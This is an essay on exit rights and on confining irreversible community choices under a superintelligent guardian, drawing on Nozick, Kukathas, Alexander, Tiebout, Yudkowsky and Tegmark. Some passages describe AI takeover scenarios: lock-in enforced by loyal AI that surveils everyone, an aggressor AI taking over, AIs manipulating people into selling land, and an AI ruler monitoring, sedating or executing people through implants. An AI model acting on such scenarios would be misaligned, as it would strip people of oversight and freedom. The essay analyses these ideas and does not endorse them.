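# Exit rights and confining irreversible choices to the groups that make them

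## The question, its terms and three example communities

An exit right is a member's right to leave a community. The idea is old in liberal political thought, and several writers now apply it to advanced AI. They imagine many self-governing communities living side by side while a superintelligence, an AI far more capable than people at nearly every task, keeps the peace. Anyone who dislikes one community's rules can move to another. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures*, a 2026 survey, treats exit as the means of enforcing the whole arrangement, since nobody can be trapped in a utopia they can leave.

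Suppose people have charged the superintelligence with keeping humanity's options open. The hard case is a community that asks permission to do something permanent, such as fixing its values for good, merging with AI, or renouncing technology. If the superintelligence forbids every such step, it overrules the people it serves on the matters they may care about most. If it permits them, some people may permanently take away the options of others, including their own children. Confinement is the proposed solution. The group may bind itself, provided that it binds no one outside the group and that people inside who never agreed keep a real choice. It is far from clear that both conditions can hold at once.

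### Terms

An irreversible choice is one that neither the people who make it nor their successors can later undo by any means available to them. Felling a four-hundred-year-old oak is an example. Whether a choice is irreversible can change as new means become available. A tattoo, for instance, was close to irreversible until clinics had lasers. A superintelligence could presumably reverse many things that people cannot, so a community that wants permanence may have to ask it to promise not to help reverse its choices.

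Lock-in is a state in which a value, rule or institution will persist indefinitely, whatever later people want. A small example is a family trust that has no amendment clause and that no court will vary, so the grandchildren cannot sell the house even though all of them want to. Definitions of lock-in differ. The philosopher Toby Ord defines it as a state in which key aspects of a civilisation's future have become almost impossible to change. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023), in *AGI and Lock-in*, instead say that a feature locks in at a given moment if there was notable uncertainty beforehand about how it would turn out in the long run, and much less afterwards. They avoid Ord's wording because it requires someone to say who has which options, which is unclear for a being built to dislike certain changes, since it might be unable to change its mind or only unwilling. The philosopher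 William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), has a related worry about rulers who could alter their society at any time but never will. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman concede that their definition has a drawback, which is that it does not separate a rash decision from the settled view of a thoughtful society that remains open to argument. That difference matters a great deal for exit rights, which is a reason to keep the wishes of later people in the definition.

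Confinement means keeping the effects of a community's irreversible choice within that community, so that outsiders keep the options they had. Temporary choices can also be confined. For example, a town that votes to ban alcohol sales confines its decision if the pubs in the next town stay open. The framework is the set of common rules under which many self-governing communities coexist. The lease in a block of flats is similar. It covers noise and fire doors and leaves the rest to each household.

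The guardian is the superintelligence, or other authority, that enforces the rules between communities and protects the right to leave them. A state acts as the guardian of a monastery when it lets the abbot run the place but sends the police if he locks the monks in. *Mapping Positive Visions of Post-AGI Futures* points out that a guardian must be able to override anybody, which makes it the one authority that nobody can exit.

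A formal exit right is a rule that nobody may use force to stop a member from leaving. A member has effective exit if she also knows she can leave, can afford to, can survive leaving and has somewhere to go. An employee who may resign at any time has a formal exit right, but she may not have effective exit if her visa, flat and health insurance all come with the job. *Farewell to Westphalia* (2025), which discusses self-governing communities organised on blockchains (shared digital ledgers), gives a clearer example. A citizen has spent most of her life in a community with its own currency and holds all her savings in that currency. The community lets her take every coin with her, but the coins may be worth nothing outside it. The community might also withhold payments from retirees who leave, or argue that it is entitled to make leaving difficult.

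### The covenant, merging and abstaining communities

Three invented communities will serve as running examples. Each has 50,000 adult founders, its own territory and a unanimous vote. The assumption of unanimity deliberately favors the communities. It means that no founder dissents, so any remaining difficulty comes from people who had no vote.

The covenant community lives on an island and fixes its values permanently. Its founders have written a religious law covering worship, marriage, property and schooling, with no procedure for amending it, and they want an AI to apply it for ever. Some of them also want to alter their own brains so that their faith can never weaken. MacAskill's Forethought essay describes how a zealot might choose unshakeable certainty, after which no new evidence could change the belief. The law becomes irreversible for everyone who will ever live on the island,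 while the certainty becomes irreversible only for the founders who alter their brains. In this example, 12,000 children live on the island on the day of the vote. They take no part in it, and neither does anyone born later. In a sense, the vote also excludes the founders' later selves, some of whom would have changed their minds.

The merging community occupies a river valley full of data centres, and its members join their minds to AI in stages. They first get implants that let them share memories with one another and with AI systems. Later they move their minds onto computers and give up their bodies. At some point, which nobody can identify exactly in advance, the process becomes irreversible for each founder because no separate person remains to take back out. The minds that emerge get no vote on the merger. Neither do the copies those minds will make of themselves, or the people in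 the next valley, who acquire a neighbour that may think much faster than they do.

The abstaining community farms a plateau and renounces advanced technology, including AI, gene editing and most of modern medicine. Without the guardian, this would seem the easiest of the three choices to undo, because later generations could simply start using the technology. The founders therefore ask the guardian to keep it out permanently, even if their descendants plead for it. The choice is permanent mostly because of the guardian's promise, but partly because of biology, since a child who dies of a disease that doctors across the border routinely cure cannot be brought back. The people absent from the decision are again the children and their descendants. Philosophers use the term "right to an open future" for their interest in reaching adulthood with a wide range of lives still available.

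All these absentees inside the communities are later members, meaning people or minds who belong to a community but took no part in its founding choice.

### Why such a choice could last

Sects and states have tried to make their arrangements permanent before, with poor results. The Nazi "Thousand-Year Reich", for example, lasted twelve years. Finnveden and colleagues attribute past failures to foreign intervention, the ageing and death of leaders, new technologies that favoured new values, and internal rebellion. Karnofsky (2021), in *Weak point in “most important century”*, adds natural disasters and rulers' inability to see everything that happens under them. How much each cause mattered is uncertain. The economist Bryan Caplan holds that succession was by far the largest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China, but an analysis by Anders Sandberg, also cited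 in *AGI and Lock-in*, suggests that the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer without ageing.

*AGI and Lock-in* argues that artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as AI that does every task at least as well and as cheaply as any particular human, could remove most of these causes. It argues that people could use AGI to build an institution that competently pursues almost any chosen values for millions of years, and plausibly for trillions. This claim is about feasibility, and it leaves open how likely anyone is to try.

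Scriptures and constitutions have lasted for centuries partly because scribes and printers could copy them unchanged, as MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) note in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*. But a text holds little information, and nobody can ask the Bible's writers what they think of gene editing. A stored mind would hold far more, whether it is a whole-brain emulation (a working digital copy of a human brain) or an AI that has spent years questioning the founders about awkward cases.

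Stored data decays, so the next step is error correction. The simplest method keeps several copies and trusts the majority. If each of three copies goes wrong independently with probability *p*, the majority is wrong with probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*) + *p*³. For *p* = 1%, that is about 0.03%, and with five copies about 0.001%; the chance of error falls exponentially as the number of copies grows. Better codes achieve the same protection with less extra storage. Similarly, several machines can run each part of a calculation and pass the most common output to the next part. All of this assumes that errors occur independently, but a meteor could destroy several copies at once. The institution therefore keeps copies in many distant places and replaces any that it loses. After that, only a worldwide catastrophe or a deliberate attack could destroy the record.

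An exact record still needs interpreting, so when a new dilemma arises, the institution starts up the stored mind in its original condition and asks it to judge. MacAskill compares this to a Supreme Court that could summon the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton. The stored mind has had no time to drift, but it must learn the facts of the case, and the order in which it learns them may sway it. The institution therefore runs many copies, briefs each one differently and lets them argue. It is a warning sign if the better-informed copies reach a conclusion that the less-informed ones would reject as a betrayal. A sufficiently cautious institution would then pick some tolerable option, keep its systems away from the troublesome argument and, in the extreme case, halt philosophical inquiry altogether.

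The last issue is enforcement. Past rulers depended on soldiers and officials who could change sides. AI systems loyal to the original values could do all the necessary work, supervised by other systems and frequently reset to a tested state. They could also watch everyone else. *AGI and Lock-in* gives a 2022 rental price of about $10 an hour for computing power probably equal to or greater than a human brain's. At that price, having one AI system watch each of 50,000 founders around the clock would cost about $4.4 billion a year, and the price of computation has historically fallen at least sixfold per decade.

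The authors consider the storage and defence parts of the argument solid, but are less sure about loyalty. The scheme fails if nobody learns to give AI systems the intended goals, though the authors think this would probably lead to rule by misaligned AI rather than a return to ordinary politics. It could also fail through an unidentified source of drift. Even a dominant institution would end if a stronger alien civilisation arrived, usable resources ran out, or a physical event disrupted the whole universe. All sufficiently ambitious moral inquiry may also converge on similar conduct, in which case only institutions that refuse to inquire could keep different values. The authors give at least a 20% chance that a society could remain stable for a trillion years. They are much more confident about millions of years on Earth, because a society could achieve that by stagnating.

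In *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a reply to a book by MacAskill, Robin Hanson (2022) doubts that immortality brings stable values. Firms, cities and nations are roughly immortal, yet their values change, and software is immortal but still rots. The resets in *AGI and Lock-in* answer part of this objection, because a judge, unlike a city's founders, can be restored from a backup. But old software often fails because everything around it has changed, and a restored judge faces a changed world too. Hanson's doubt therefore applies most to a community that keeps developing and least to one that stands still.

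Unlike the institution in *AGI and Lock-in*, none of the three communities would dominate the world. Karnofsky writes that competition between societies is the source of change that technology seems least likely to remove, although treaties or strong defences might remove it. Japan nearly eliminated guns during its long isolation, then took them up again after an American fleet appeared in 1853. A guardian would have turned the fleet back, because it gives a small community protection that the community could never obtain on its own. MacAskill accepts that a single country could lock itself in indefinitely if it stably kept its share of global power.

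Caplan argues that Soviet party members lost their faith when they saw richer and happier societies abroad. Effective exit requires that members know about life elsewhere, so residents of the covenant island could lose faith in the same way. This need not weaken the law, because the AI enforces it whether or not residents believe in it. But they might leave, and the covenant could then last forever with hardly anyone under it.

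The other two communities differ in how well they can keep themselves from changing. Once the merging community runs on computers, its members need not age, and Karnofsky's *Digital people would be an even bigger deal* notes that the designers of a virtual environment could build it to enforce stability. The abstaining community has given up the tools that this argument relies on. Its members die and their children replace them, so its permanence depends almost entirely on the guardian.

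A community can also reach permanence without asking for it at the start. MacAskill describes "lock-in escape velocity", in which rulers secure ten years in power, use them to secure the next twenty, and use those to secure forty. If a guardian grants only temporary bindings, they could still add up to a permanent one that it never approved.

### Positions and questions

The table lists four answers to the communities' request and the four questions that divide the people who give them.

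| | Subject | In brief |
|---|---|---|
| Position | Let communities bind themselves | Grant the request when the founders consent, under thin common rules such as the philosopher Robert Nozick's framework for utopia. |
| Position | Allow it only where members can really leave | Grant the request only if effective exit exists, for later members as well as founders. |
| Position | Postpone irreversible choices everywhere | Refuse for now and aim for what some writers call viatopia, a way station that keeps good futures within reach. |
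| Position | Some choices belong to everyone | Reserve certain choices for humanity as a whole, even when a community is unanimous. |
| Question | Spillovers between communities | Can one community's choice leave outsiders' options as they were? |
| Question | Children | What may founders decide for people born under their choice? |
| Question | Minds made to agree | Does consent count when someone designed the mind that gives it? |
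| Question | Control of the guardian | Who can change the guardian's rules, or get out from under them? |

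## The case for letting communities bind themselves

The simplest answer is to allow the covenant, merging and abstaining communities. On this view, adults may live with whoever will have them, under whatever rules they accept, including rules that bind them permanently. Outsiders have no right to prevent a choice just because they think it foolish. The guardian keeps the peace, protects exit and does little else. The best-known defence is the final chapter of Robert Nozick's *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), which argues for a minimal state that protects only life, liberty, property and contracts. Nozick wrote the chapter to stand without the theory of rights in the rest of the book, so readers who reject that theory can still assess its argument.

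### Worlds that anyone may leave

Nozick begins by asking you to imagine a world to live in, with any inhabitants you like, which then comes into existence. Every rational inhabitant has the same power. They may stay, or they may imagine other worlds and move there, and everyone in those worlds may do the same. If people leave your world, it continues without them, and you may leave it too. Nozick calls a world that all its rational inhabitants may leave an "association". If a world forbids some of them to emigrate to some association they can imagine, he calls it an "east-berlin", because the Berlin Wall was still standing when he wrote.

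Most imagined worlds would empty quickly if their inhabitants were free to leave. A world is stable if all its original inhabitants choose to stay. That means no inhabitant can imagine another world that she would rather live in and that she believes would last if everyone there could also leave. You might prefer a world in which everybody waits on you, but you know that the others would leave, so it gives you no reason to leave the world you are in.

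Nobody can exploit the members of a stable association against their will. If you imagine a world in which you are an absolute monarch living off your subjects, they will all leave for the same world without you, where they are better off. The same reasoning applies to any number of exploiters. In general, an association of a set of people *A* is stable only if no smaller group *S* within *A* could make all its members better off by forming an association of its own, because such a group would secede. This condition is closely related to what game theorists call the core of a game, the set of allocations that no coalition can improve on for all its members by leaving with what it has.

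In Nozick's model, each member receives what he adds to the group. If eleven farmers together grow 110 sacks of grain a year, and ten of them would grow 98 without the eleventh, his marginal contribution is 12 sacks. If he demands 40, the others get 7 each. They would get 9.8 each without him, so they leave. They will keep him for anything up to 12. If they offer him only 5, another association that would gain as much from his presence can offer 6, and a third can offer 7, until the offers reach 12. The associations cannot conspire to hold his share down, because he can always imagine one that has not joined the conspiracy. In Nozick's notation, a group admits a newcomer only if *U*(admitting him) ≥ *U*(excluding him), where *U* is the group's utility, and competition raises his share until the two sides are equal.

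The members may also divide things on some other principle, such as equal shares, if they all accept it. A dissenter would move to a world of people who agreed with her. Nozick concedes that the principle they accept might be atrocious. The model therefore protects people from being exploited against their will, but not from terrible arrangements that they all accept.

Nozick's thought experiment also needs a limit on what the imaginer may imagine. Otherwise you could fill your world with people who want above all else to be your slaves, and they would never leave. Nozick therefore forbids describing people in a way that, as far as the imaginer knows, guarantees they will want to live in the imagined world. The ban covers wants that follow logically from the description and wants that come from an upbringing the imaginer knows will produce them.

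Nozick calls this argument intuitive and does not prove that any stable association exists. If a community of *n* people produced a total benefit of *n*², equal shares would give each person *n*, and people would keep leaving for larger communities. People might also stay under an exploiter because they could not agree on how to divide the gains from leaving. He thinks stability is more likely given that much of what people get from living together, such as company and a place in a normal social life, takes nothing from the others.

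### From the model to a framework

In the real world, the nearest thing to the model is a wide range of communities that people may found, enter if the members will admit them, reshape and leave. Nozick calls this arrangement the framework, and lists four ways in which it falls short:

- Nobody can create the companions she wants, so a founder may find too few willing people to keep her community alive.
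- Communities impinge on one another, which leads to disputes and a need for self-defence. In the model, one association affects another only by drawing away its members.
- It costs something to find out about other communities and to move to them.
- Some communities will try to keep members ignorant of the alternatives, so that they do not leave.

A capable guardian could narrow the last two gaps by telling people which communities they could join and taking them there. The merging community could close the first by copying minds or making new ones, although it would then need Nozick's restriction on designed wants. The remaining gap, friction between communities, might well grow as communities became more powerful.

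Nozick accepts that the closest available approach to the model may not be the best, because when some conditions of an ideal are out of reach, satisfying the others may make matters worse. He therefore offers separate arguments for the framework, which he says support it but do not establish it. One is that people differ. He names three dozen people, including Wittgenstein, Elizabeth Taylor and Moses, and asks what single society would suit them all. Another is that people make different trade-offs among the things they value, so a range of communities will satisfy more people than any one could.

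Nozick's argument from ignorance matters most for irreversible choices. He says that even if one kind of society were best for everybody, nobody could discover it by designing it. People have to try many communities, leave or change those they dislike, and imitate the ones that work. This process, which he calls a filter, requires less knowledge than design because people need only recognise what they do not want. It also improves as it runs, because better communities raise people's standards and give the next founders better ideas. A community that failed can be tried again when conditions have changed, whereas evolution cannot easily bring back a discarded mutation.

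*Robert Nozick's Political Philosophy*, an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes the framework as a discovery procedure and compares it with John Stuart Mill's experiments in living. It also reports evidence Nozick drew from Israel in the 1970s, where people could live on a kibbutz, whose members shared work and income, or somewhere more conventional. About 6% of adults chose the kibbutz, and in a 1978 essay Nozick took this as a fair indication of how many people want socialism when they have a decent alternative.

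The framework excludes anyone who would force others into a favoured way of life, whom Nozick calls imperialistic utopians. He does not object to missionaries, who hope to persuade everyone, or to existential utopians, who only want their way of life to exist somewhere. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a difficulty with excluding imperialists. If they are excluded because coercion violates rights, the chapter depends on the theory it was supposed to do without. If they are excluded because coercion spoils the search, an imperialist can reply that a contest without rules would be even more informative, since it would show which communities can defend themselves. As a possible solution, the entry suggests that imperialists continue to exist under the framework and the other communities learn to cooperate against them.

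The covenant founders look like existential utopians because they want only one island and will leave the rest of the world alone, but they treat the people who will live on that island in three hundred years much more as imperialists would.

### Strict communities in a permissive framework

Communities within Nozick's libertarian framework need not be libertarian themselves. They may restrict books, regulate sex or protect members from their own bad choices, though Nozick would not allow a state to do any of these things. They may also refuse to let members opt out of individual rules. A small communist settlement can tell a member who wants to keep his earnings that he must share them or leave, even if exempting him would be easy.

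Nozick holds that a nation, by contrast, must let people opt out of comparable schemes. He attributes the difference to the fact that members of a face-to-face community cannot avoid one another's nonconformity, and that they can own their land jointly, which entitles them to make rules for it. He does not think the number of alternatives explains it. If almost everyone wanted to live in communist settlements and no other kind could survive, a dissenter would have to conform, and in his view nobody would have violated her rights.

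Of these two grounds, only joint ownership fits the running examples. In a community with 50,000 adult founders, most members will never meet, and they can avoid a nonconformist as easily as the citizens of a small country can. But the founders do hold their own territory, and they voted unanimously. The problem is that the people who inherit the island would ordinarily also inherit the right to change its rules, which the founders want to remove.

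Nozick is less comfortable with communities that change their character. Telling a critic not to join is a better answer than telling a member to leave, because someone who has spent decades in a place has friends and ties there. He proposes a contract that requires the community to compensate its members if it departs from an agreed structure, and they can use the money to move away. This gives the covenant community a decent argument, because adults who join a place that can never change know what rules they will be living under in forty years, unlike residents of an ordinary town.

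He also holds that nobody may impose compulsory information programmes or waiting periods on new communities to protect people from their own bad decisions. A guardian that followed him could not make the merging founders wait even a year before taking an irreversible step. Once founded, such a community may use its freedom as it likes, and people are "free to stagnate if they wish".

### Kukathas on conscience

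The political theorist Chandran Kukathas reaches a similar conclusion without relying on discovery. In "Are There Any Cultural Rights?" (1992) he argues against special rights for cultural groups, which the philosopher Will Kymlicka had defended by arguing that people need a secure culture in order to choose how to live. Kukathas replies that groups form, split and dissolve, partly in response to the laws around them, and that their leaders often want different things from ordinary members. A legal right granted to the group may therefore strengthen the leaders against everyone else. He would treat a cultural community as a kind of voluntary association whose authority lasts as long as its members acquiesce in it, and he considers the right to leave the crucial individual right.

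The theory rests on *The Liberal Archipelago* (2003). Kukathas argues that people who disagree about nearly everything else still share a basic interest in living as their conscience requires, or at least in not having to act against it. People usually need others to live this way, so they must be free to associate with those who share their convictions and to part from those who do not. Kukathas compares a good society to a group of islands, each with its own authority, in a sea of mutual toleration. Some communities will be intolerant, but the others still tolerate them, because toleration limited to liberal communities would exclude most of the people who need it.

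Many liberals want the central authority to go further and ensure that members can examine and revise their way of life, for instance through schooling. Kukathas argues that it has no right to promote autonomy this way. A woman can live by her conscience without having weighed the alternatives, and if her conscience tells her to obey her elders, training her to question them imposes someone else's ideal on her. He also distrusts the authority that would run the programme, because an authority strong enough to reform every illiberal community can impose its mistakes on all of them at once. Many smaller authorities will also make mistakes, some of them cruel, but they will not all make the same ones.

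Kukathas asks only for a formal exit right. The community need not pay a departing member's fare, refund her contributions or teach her about life elsewhere. If every other community were closed to outsiders, a member could be free to leave but have nowhere to go. Kukathas concedes in the 1992 article that the right has substance only if there is a wider society open to people who leave.

Kukathas's argument applies to irreversible choices better than Nozick's filter does, because a devout community has an interest in living by its conscience even if it never learns anything or changes its mind. But consciences do change, and Kukathas bases authority on continuing acquiescence. If in a hundred years nobody on the covenant island accepted its law and an AI still applied it, then by his account the law would have no authority over anyone there, however sincere the founders were.

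### Alexander's Archipelago

The blogger Scott Alexander reaches the same image by starting from a problem within liberalism. *Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* (2014) contrasts two versions of the principle that people may do as they like unless they harm others. The strict version counts only violence, theft and the like as harm. Alexander thinks this ignores real effects, such as a cigarette billboard leading more people to smoke. The loose version also counts indirect damage to the social fabric. Every group can then claim that its opponents are causing such damage, which brings back the fights over how others live that liberalism was meant to end.

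His solution is to let people sort themselves. A wizard reveals an uninhabited archipelago and gives a ship to anyone who can gather enough like-minded friends to start a self-sustaining colony. Conservatives found communities with wholesome films and no sexual deviancy, and people who want to lose weight found one where nobody may leave open boxes of doughnuts in the doctors' lounge. Each colony has a charter that sets out its ideals and system of government, which may be a democracy or an absolute monarchy.

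A central government, UniGov, has a short list of powers. It runs the only common army, which it uses to stop any community that tries to invade another and can also send against a community whose carbon emissions threaten its neighbours. It prevents what Alexander calls memetic contamination. Each community decides how much outside information it wants, and nobody may broadcast unwanted media at it or bring televisions into a settlement that has chosen a primitive life. UniGov also guarantees exit. Anyone can go to a nearby embassy and get a free flight out, and if her community tries to stop her, UniGov destroys its city. The capital admits everyone, so there is always somewhere to go. Finally, UniGov collects taxes, and people who received an expensive education in a high-tax community may have to pay extra if they move away to avoid paying for anyone else's.

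*Archipelago and Atomic Communitarianism* acknowledges its resemblance to Nozick, and mainly adds tax rules and some strict laws on how children are raised. Alexander also argues that exit can improve communities from within. A factory town whose workers can all leave for the cooperative down the road will probably let them form a union. He accepts the uncomfortable implications of his view. He would let white separatists live apart, provided that a strong central government stopped communities from hurting one another and taxed the richer ones to help the poorer.

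Critics of the essay have said that we can conclude nothing from a story in which a wizard supplies both the land and the government. Defenders answer that no model fully matches the real world, but that this one helps people judge whether a particular change, such as Texas leaving the United States, would bring us closer to the Archipelago or further from it. Alexander does not think the Archipelago is practical, since there is no empty frontier and few people move for political reasons even when they easily could. He recommends steps towards it, such as letting a conservative Christian law school in Canada keep its rules. The critics' objection is weaker for a world with a superintelligent guardian, because the guardian would resemble the wizard fairly closely.

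Another complaint is that the communities would fall apart, because people like strict rules for others but would sail off and start again the first time the rules went against them, until most islands held one or two people. This seems exaggerated, since property, friends and jobs hold people in place. Leaving also need not cancel every obligation, and Nozick counts the member who leaves after committing an offence as an unsolved problem. But the worry does explain why a community might want an irreversible commitment, which may be the only way to sustain a demanding way of life if members could otherwise leave whenever the rules become burdensome.

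Critics also point out that a self-sustaining colony with modern comforts would have to be large, and that people might put up with oppression to keep those comforts. Trade between islands, which the essay does not forbid, would ease the problem. A harder objection is that the essay does not explain who serves in UniGov's army, who chooses its officials or how residents can vote out a government that taxes them. Alexander imagines that everyone is proud to belong to the one institution that lets them be different, but he presents this as part of a fantasy, and pride would not protect residents if the government went wrong.

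### Moving as a way of choosing

Economists have studied a version of this idea since the 1950s. Residents can enjoy a town park whether or not they admit how much they value it, so they have reason to understate its value to keep their taxes down. In "A Pure Theory of Local Expenditures" (1956), Charles Tiebout argued that people reveal what they want when they choose where to live. A family that moves to a town with good schools and high taxes has shown that it values the schools at least as much as the extra taxes it pays for them. With enough towns and enough movement between them, local public services could match residents' preferences roughly as a market matches goods to buyers.

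Tiebout stated his assumptions openly. The table sets out all seven, with what happens to each when a move cannot be reversed.

| Tiebout's assumption | When the move is irreversible |
|---|---|
| People are fully mobile, have settled preferences and move to the community that best satisfies them | Fails. The move ends mobility, and merging or brain alteration may change the preferences that were supposed to guide it |
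| They know how communities differ and respond to the differences | Weakened. Nobody can learn by a trial stay, so people depend on reports |
| There are many communities to choose from | Holds at first. Each community that locks itself in stops offering anything new |
| Jobs do not restrict where people live; everyone lives on dividends | Unaffected. An economy in which machines did most of the work might even come close to it |
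| Services in one community neither help nor harm another | Becomes more important, because lasting harm to neighbours may have no later remedy |
| Each pattern of services has a best community size | Fails over time, because the best size changes with technology and the pattern cannot |
| Communities below that size recruit residents, and those above it discourage them | Weakened. A locked-in community can advertise, but it cannot improve what it offers |

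Tiebout returned to the subject with the political scientists Vincent Ostrom and Robert Warren in "The Organization of Government in Metropolitan Areas" (1961). Reformers at the time regarded the many overlapping authorities of American cities as a mess and wanted to merge them. Ostrom, Tiebout and Warren called such an area a polycentric political system, one with many formally independent centres of decision. They argued that it can work coherently if the centres compete, make contracts with one another and have somewhere to take their disputes. Lakewood in California, for example, bought policing and other services from Los Angeles County instead of producing its own. They also held that a public body should be large enough to contain the effects of what it does, so one that manages a river basin should cover the whole basin. Confinement requires much the same of the merging community,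 but there may be no boundary large enough to contain the effects of its choice.

In *Political Pluralism, Disagreement and Justice* (2019), the philosopher Julian Müller extends polycentricity to disputes about justice itself. Citizens of modern democracies disagree about what a just society would be, and he doubts that further argument within one set of institutions will settle it. His "polycentric democracy" lets people with different conceptions of justice live under different institutions. Everyone can then see how each conception works in practice, which is better evidence than argument alone. Like Nozick, Müller values diversity partly as a way to learn, but people living under one of these experiments are badly served if nobody can stop it.

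Being able to return matters to someone deciding whether to move. Suppose her present community is worth 5 to her, and a new one is equally likely to turn out to be worth 10 or 0. If she can return, moving is worth ½ × 10 + ½ × 5 = 7.5 on average, less the expense and trouble of the trial. If she cannot, moving is worth 5, no better than staying. That difference of 2.5 is a good part of the case for letting people choose among communities, and it is lost if the choice is permanent.

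Outsiders can still learn from a locked-in community. If the first thousand people to merge are plainly miserable, the next thousand may decide against it. But the first thousand can't benefit from the lesson, because they can't undo the merge. Outsiders also have to hear about the misery, and Alexander's rule on information might prevent that if it let a community block news going out as well as coming in.

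Learning across the archipelago could slow down too. Suppose 1% of the communities still open to change lock themselves in each decade, and nobody founds new ones. After a thousand years about 37% are still open, and after five thousand years fewer than 1%. New communities would slow the decline if there were land for them. Nozick would accept a world with only one pattern of community if everyone had freely chosen it. But in his framework, people who grew tired of that pattern could return to an alternative they had rejected, which would be impossible in a world of locked-in communities.

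### What the view would grant the three communities

The covenant founders could make their vow immediately, because Nozick allows any individual to "contract himself out" of the voluntary framework, even by selling himself into slavery. He adds that people may choose some things for themselves that nobody may choose for another, and that if everyone contracted out, the framework would operate again when the next generation came of age. The founders asked for a law that binds the island forever, but they would get one that binds only themselves, for life.

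Suppose the founders of a community alter their brains so that their faith can never weaken. None of them will ever imagine a world they would rather live in, so among themselves they form a stable association by Nozick's definition. Nozick forbids an imaginer to build such wants into other people, but he would let these founders build them into themselves. After that, the community provides no evidence for Nozick's filter, since outsiders can't judge whether its way of life is good from its stability when the members would stay in any case.

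The founders of the merging community would probably also be allowed to go ahead, without a waiting period. The problem is how the merger might affect neighbouring communities. Nozick, Alexander and the polycentric writers all give some authority the job of settling conflicts between communities, and Tiebout assumes that there are no spillovers. A valley of minds that think much faster than anyone else's may affect the next valley in ways that no tribunal can put right afterwards. If so, the view's own rules would allow the guardian to stop the merger, or at least to limit what the merged minds could do outside their territory.

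A community that abstains from technology fits the view most easily. In Alexander's account, UniGov keeps televisions out of a primitive settlement, and Nozick's freedom to stagnate covers farmers on a plateau who want to be left alone. Each generation could renounce technology again, and the guardian would protect its decision against salesmen and well-meaning doctors from across the border. But the founders want the guardian to keep technology out even if later generations on the plateau want it. Freedom of association protects a group from outsiders who would impose on it, and for those generations the outsiders would be the dead founders and the guardian acting for them.

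## Proposals that make a superintelligence the guardian

Nozick's and Alexander's proposals both need an authority that can stop any community from attacking another and will otherwise leave communities alone. Since at least 2001, writers on AI have proposed giving this job to a superintelligence. None of the writers below considers the covenant, merging or abstaining community, but their rules are mostly specific enough to work out what would happen to each.

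### The Sysop

The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky gave an early version in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), a long essay on how to build a reliably benevolent AI. He starts from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people are uploads, minds that run on computers. They live in "polises", machines perhaps a few metres across that each hold trillions of people or more, while a few biological humans remain on Earth. Everyone is at peace, apparently because everyone is free, immortal and rich. Yudkowsky finds this unconvincing because a single aggressor is enough to start a war.

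Even with perfect defences, a ruling class could create trillions of victims inside its own polis and torture them, and nobody outside could break in to help. Yudkowsky calls this the "hell polis" problem. Creating the polises would also be dangerous if each new superintelligence became the operating system of a polis and had its own definition of benevolence. Sooner or later someone would build an aggressor, which would take over everyone not already protected by another superintelligence. Yudkowsky compares this to flipping through a deck of cards until the ace of spades turns up. If each new AI had a 1-in-52 chance of being an aggressor, the chance of building 200 without one would be about 2%.

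He therefore thought that a benevolent AI would probably become a "Sysop", a single operating system for the whole Solar System. Communities might run their own virtual systems, or "Sysop skins", on top of it, but the Sysop would step in if a skin let its owner create and abuse another sentient being. People who disliked interference might hardly notice the Sysop. They could do anything they wanted with the matter they controlled, but a command to turn it into a laser aimed at someone's house would fail.

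The Sysop would offer everyone alive a choice between uploading, with an equal share of the Solar System, and staying on Earth, either permanently or while they decided. Yudkowsky borrows the word "pedestrians" for people who stay behind with twentieth-century technology. They would be slow, but nobody would be allowed to harm them. He thinks it would be fair to leave them the Earth if they made up at least as large a fraction of humanity as the Earth does of the Solar System's mass. That fraction is about three millionths, which is 18,000 of the six billion people then alive. The abstaining community's 50,000 founders would be enough to meet this condition.

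They would still not get away from AI. The Sysop would keep an unobtrusive presence on Earth to stop anyone from starting a hell polis there or trying to assimilate the other refugees. Because it respects individual wills, it would presumably also offer the founders' grandchildren the choice it had offered the founders. The merging community does better, since uploading is the standard offer and the main restriction is that the community may not absorb anyone unwilling. The covenant founders could probably run their religious law as a skin, but only over people who went on accepting it, because holding people under it against their will would be the kind of coercion the Sysop exists to prevent.

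Yudkowsky thought a benevolent AI, rather than its programmers, should decide whether to have a Sysop, and should adopt one only if it predicted good results. If the AI concluded that no single entity could be trusted with power, or that people who hate Sysops would suffer more from having one than the victims of hell polises would suffer without one, it should leave many independent civilisations instead. This is reasonable, but a community can't be sure in advance what it will be allowed to do.

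### Zones and sectors

In *Life 3.0* (2017), the physicist Max Tegmark describes a dozen possible futures with AI, two of which divide the Earth among different ways of life. The first has machine zones full of robot factories and computers, human-only zones, and mixed zones where humans live with robots, uploads and cyborgs (people with machine parts). Many superintelligences compete and cooperate under one rule, the protection of private property, including human property, and there is no single guardian. The human-only zones exist because groups of people agreed early on to ban the sale of land there to non-humans. The zones also ban enhanced people and any machine as intelligent as a human. Life in them resembles life today, but with little poverty and cures for most diseases.

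An abstaining community could set up a zone of this kind, but Tegmark explains how it might lose the zone without anyone breaking a rule. The AIs could offer people a life of luxury in exchange for land, or persuade them to campaign to end the ban on land sales. Even a determined opponent of technology might sell a field to save a sick child. The plateau's founders want a guardian to hold their descendants to the original decision for this reason, but this future has no guardian they could ask. Tegmark also doubts that the balance of power between superintelligences would last for millennia, or that they would keep respecting the property of humans they did not need.

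Property rights would let the covenant founders buy their island and enforce their law there, and the merging community do as it liked in its valley. But they would do little for people who own nothing. Tegmark notes that residents could end up in indentured servitude, and that a vindictive man could legally torture an uploaded copy of his enemy. The torture case is a small-scale version of Yudkowsky's hell polis.

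In Tegmark's other divided future, one benevolent superintelligence rules the world and splits it into sectors for people with different tastes. Some sectors are for art, learning, parties or games. There are also many religious sectors with strictly enforced rules, and a traditional sector where people grow their own food without risk of famine. Universal rules forbid harming others, making weapons and trying to build a rival superintelligence, and each sector may add its own rules. The AI itself enforces all the rules through a bracelet or implant, which it can use to monitor, sedate or execute the wearer.

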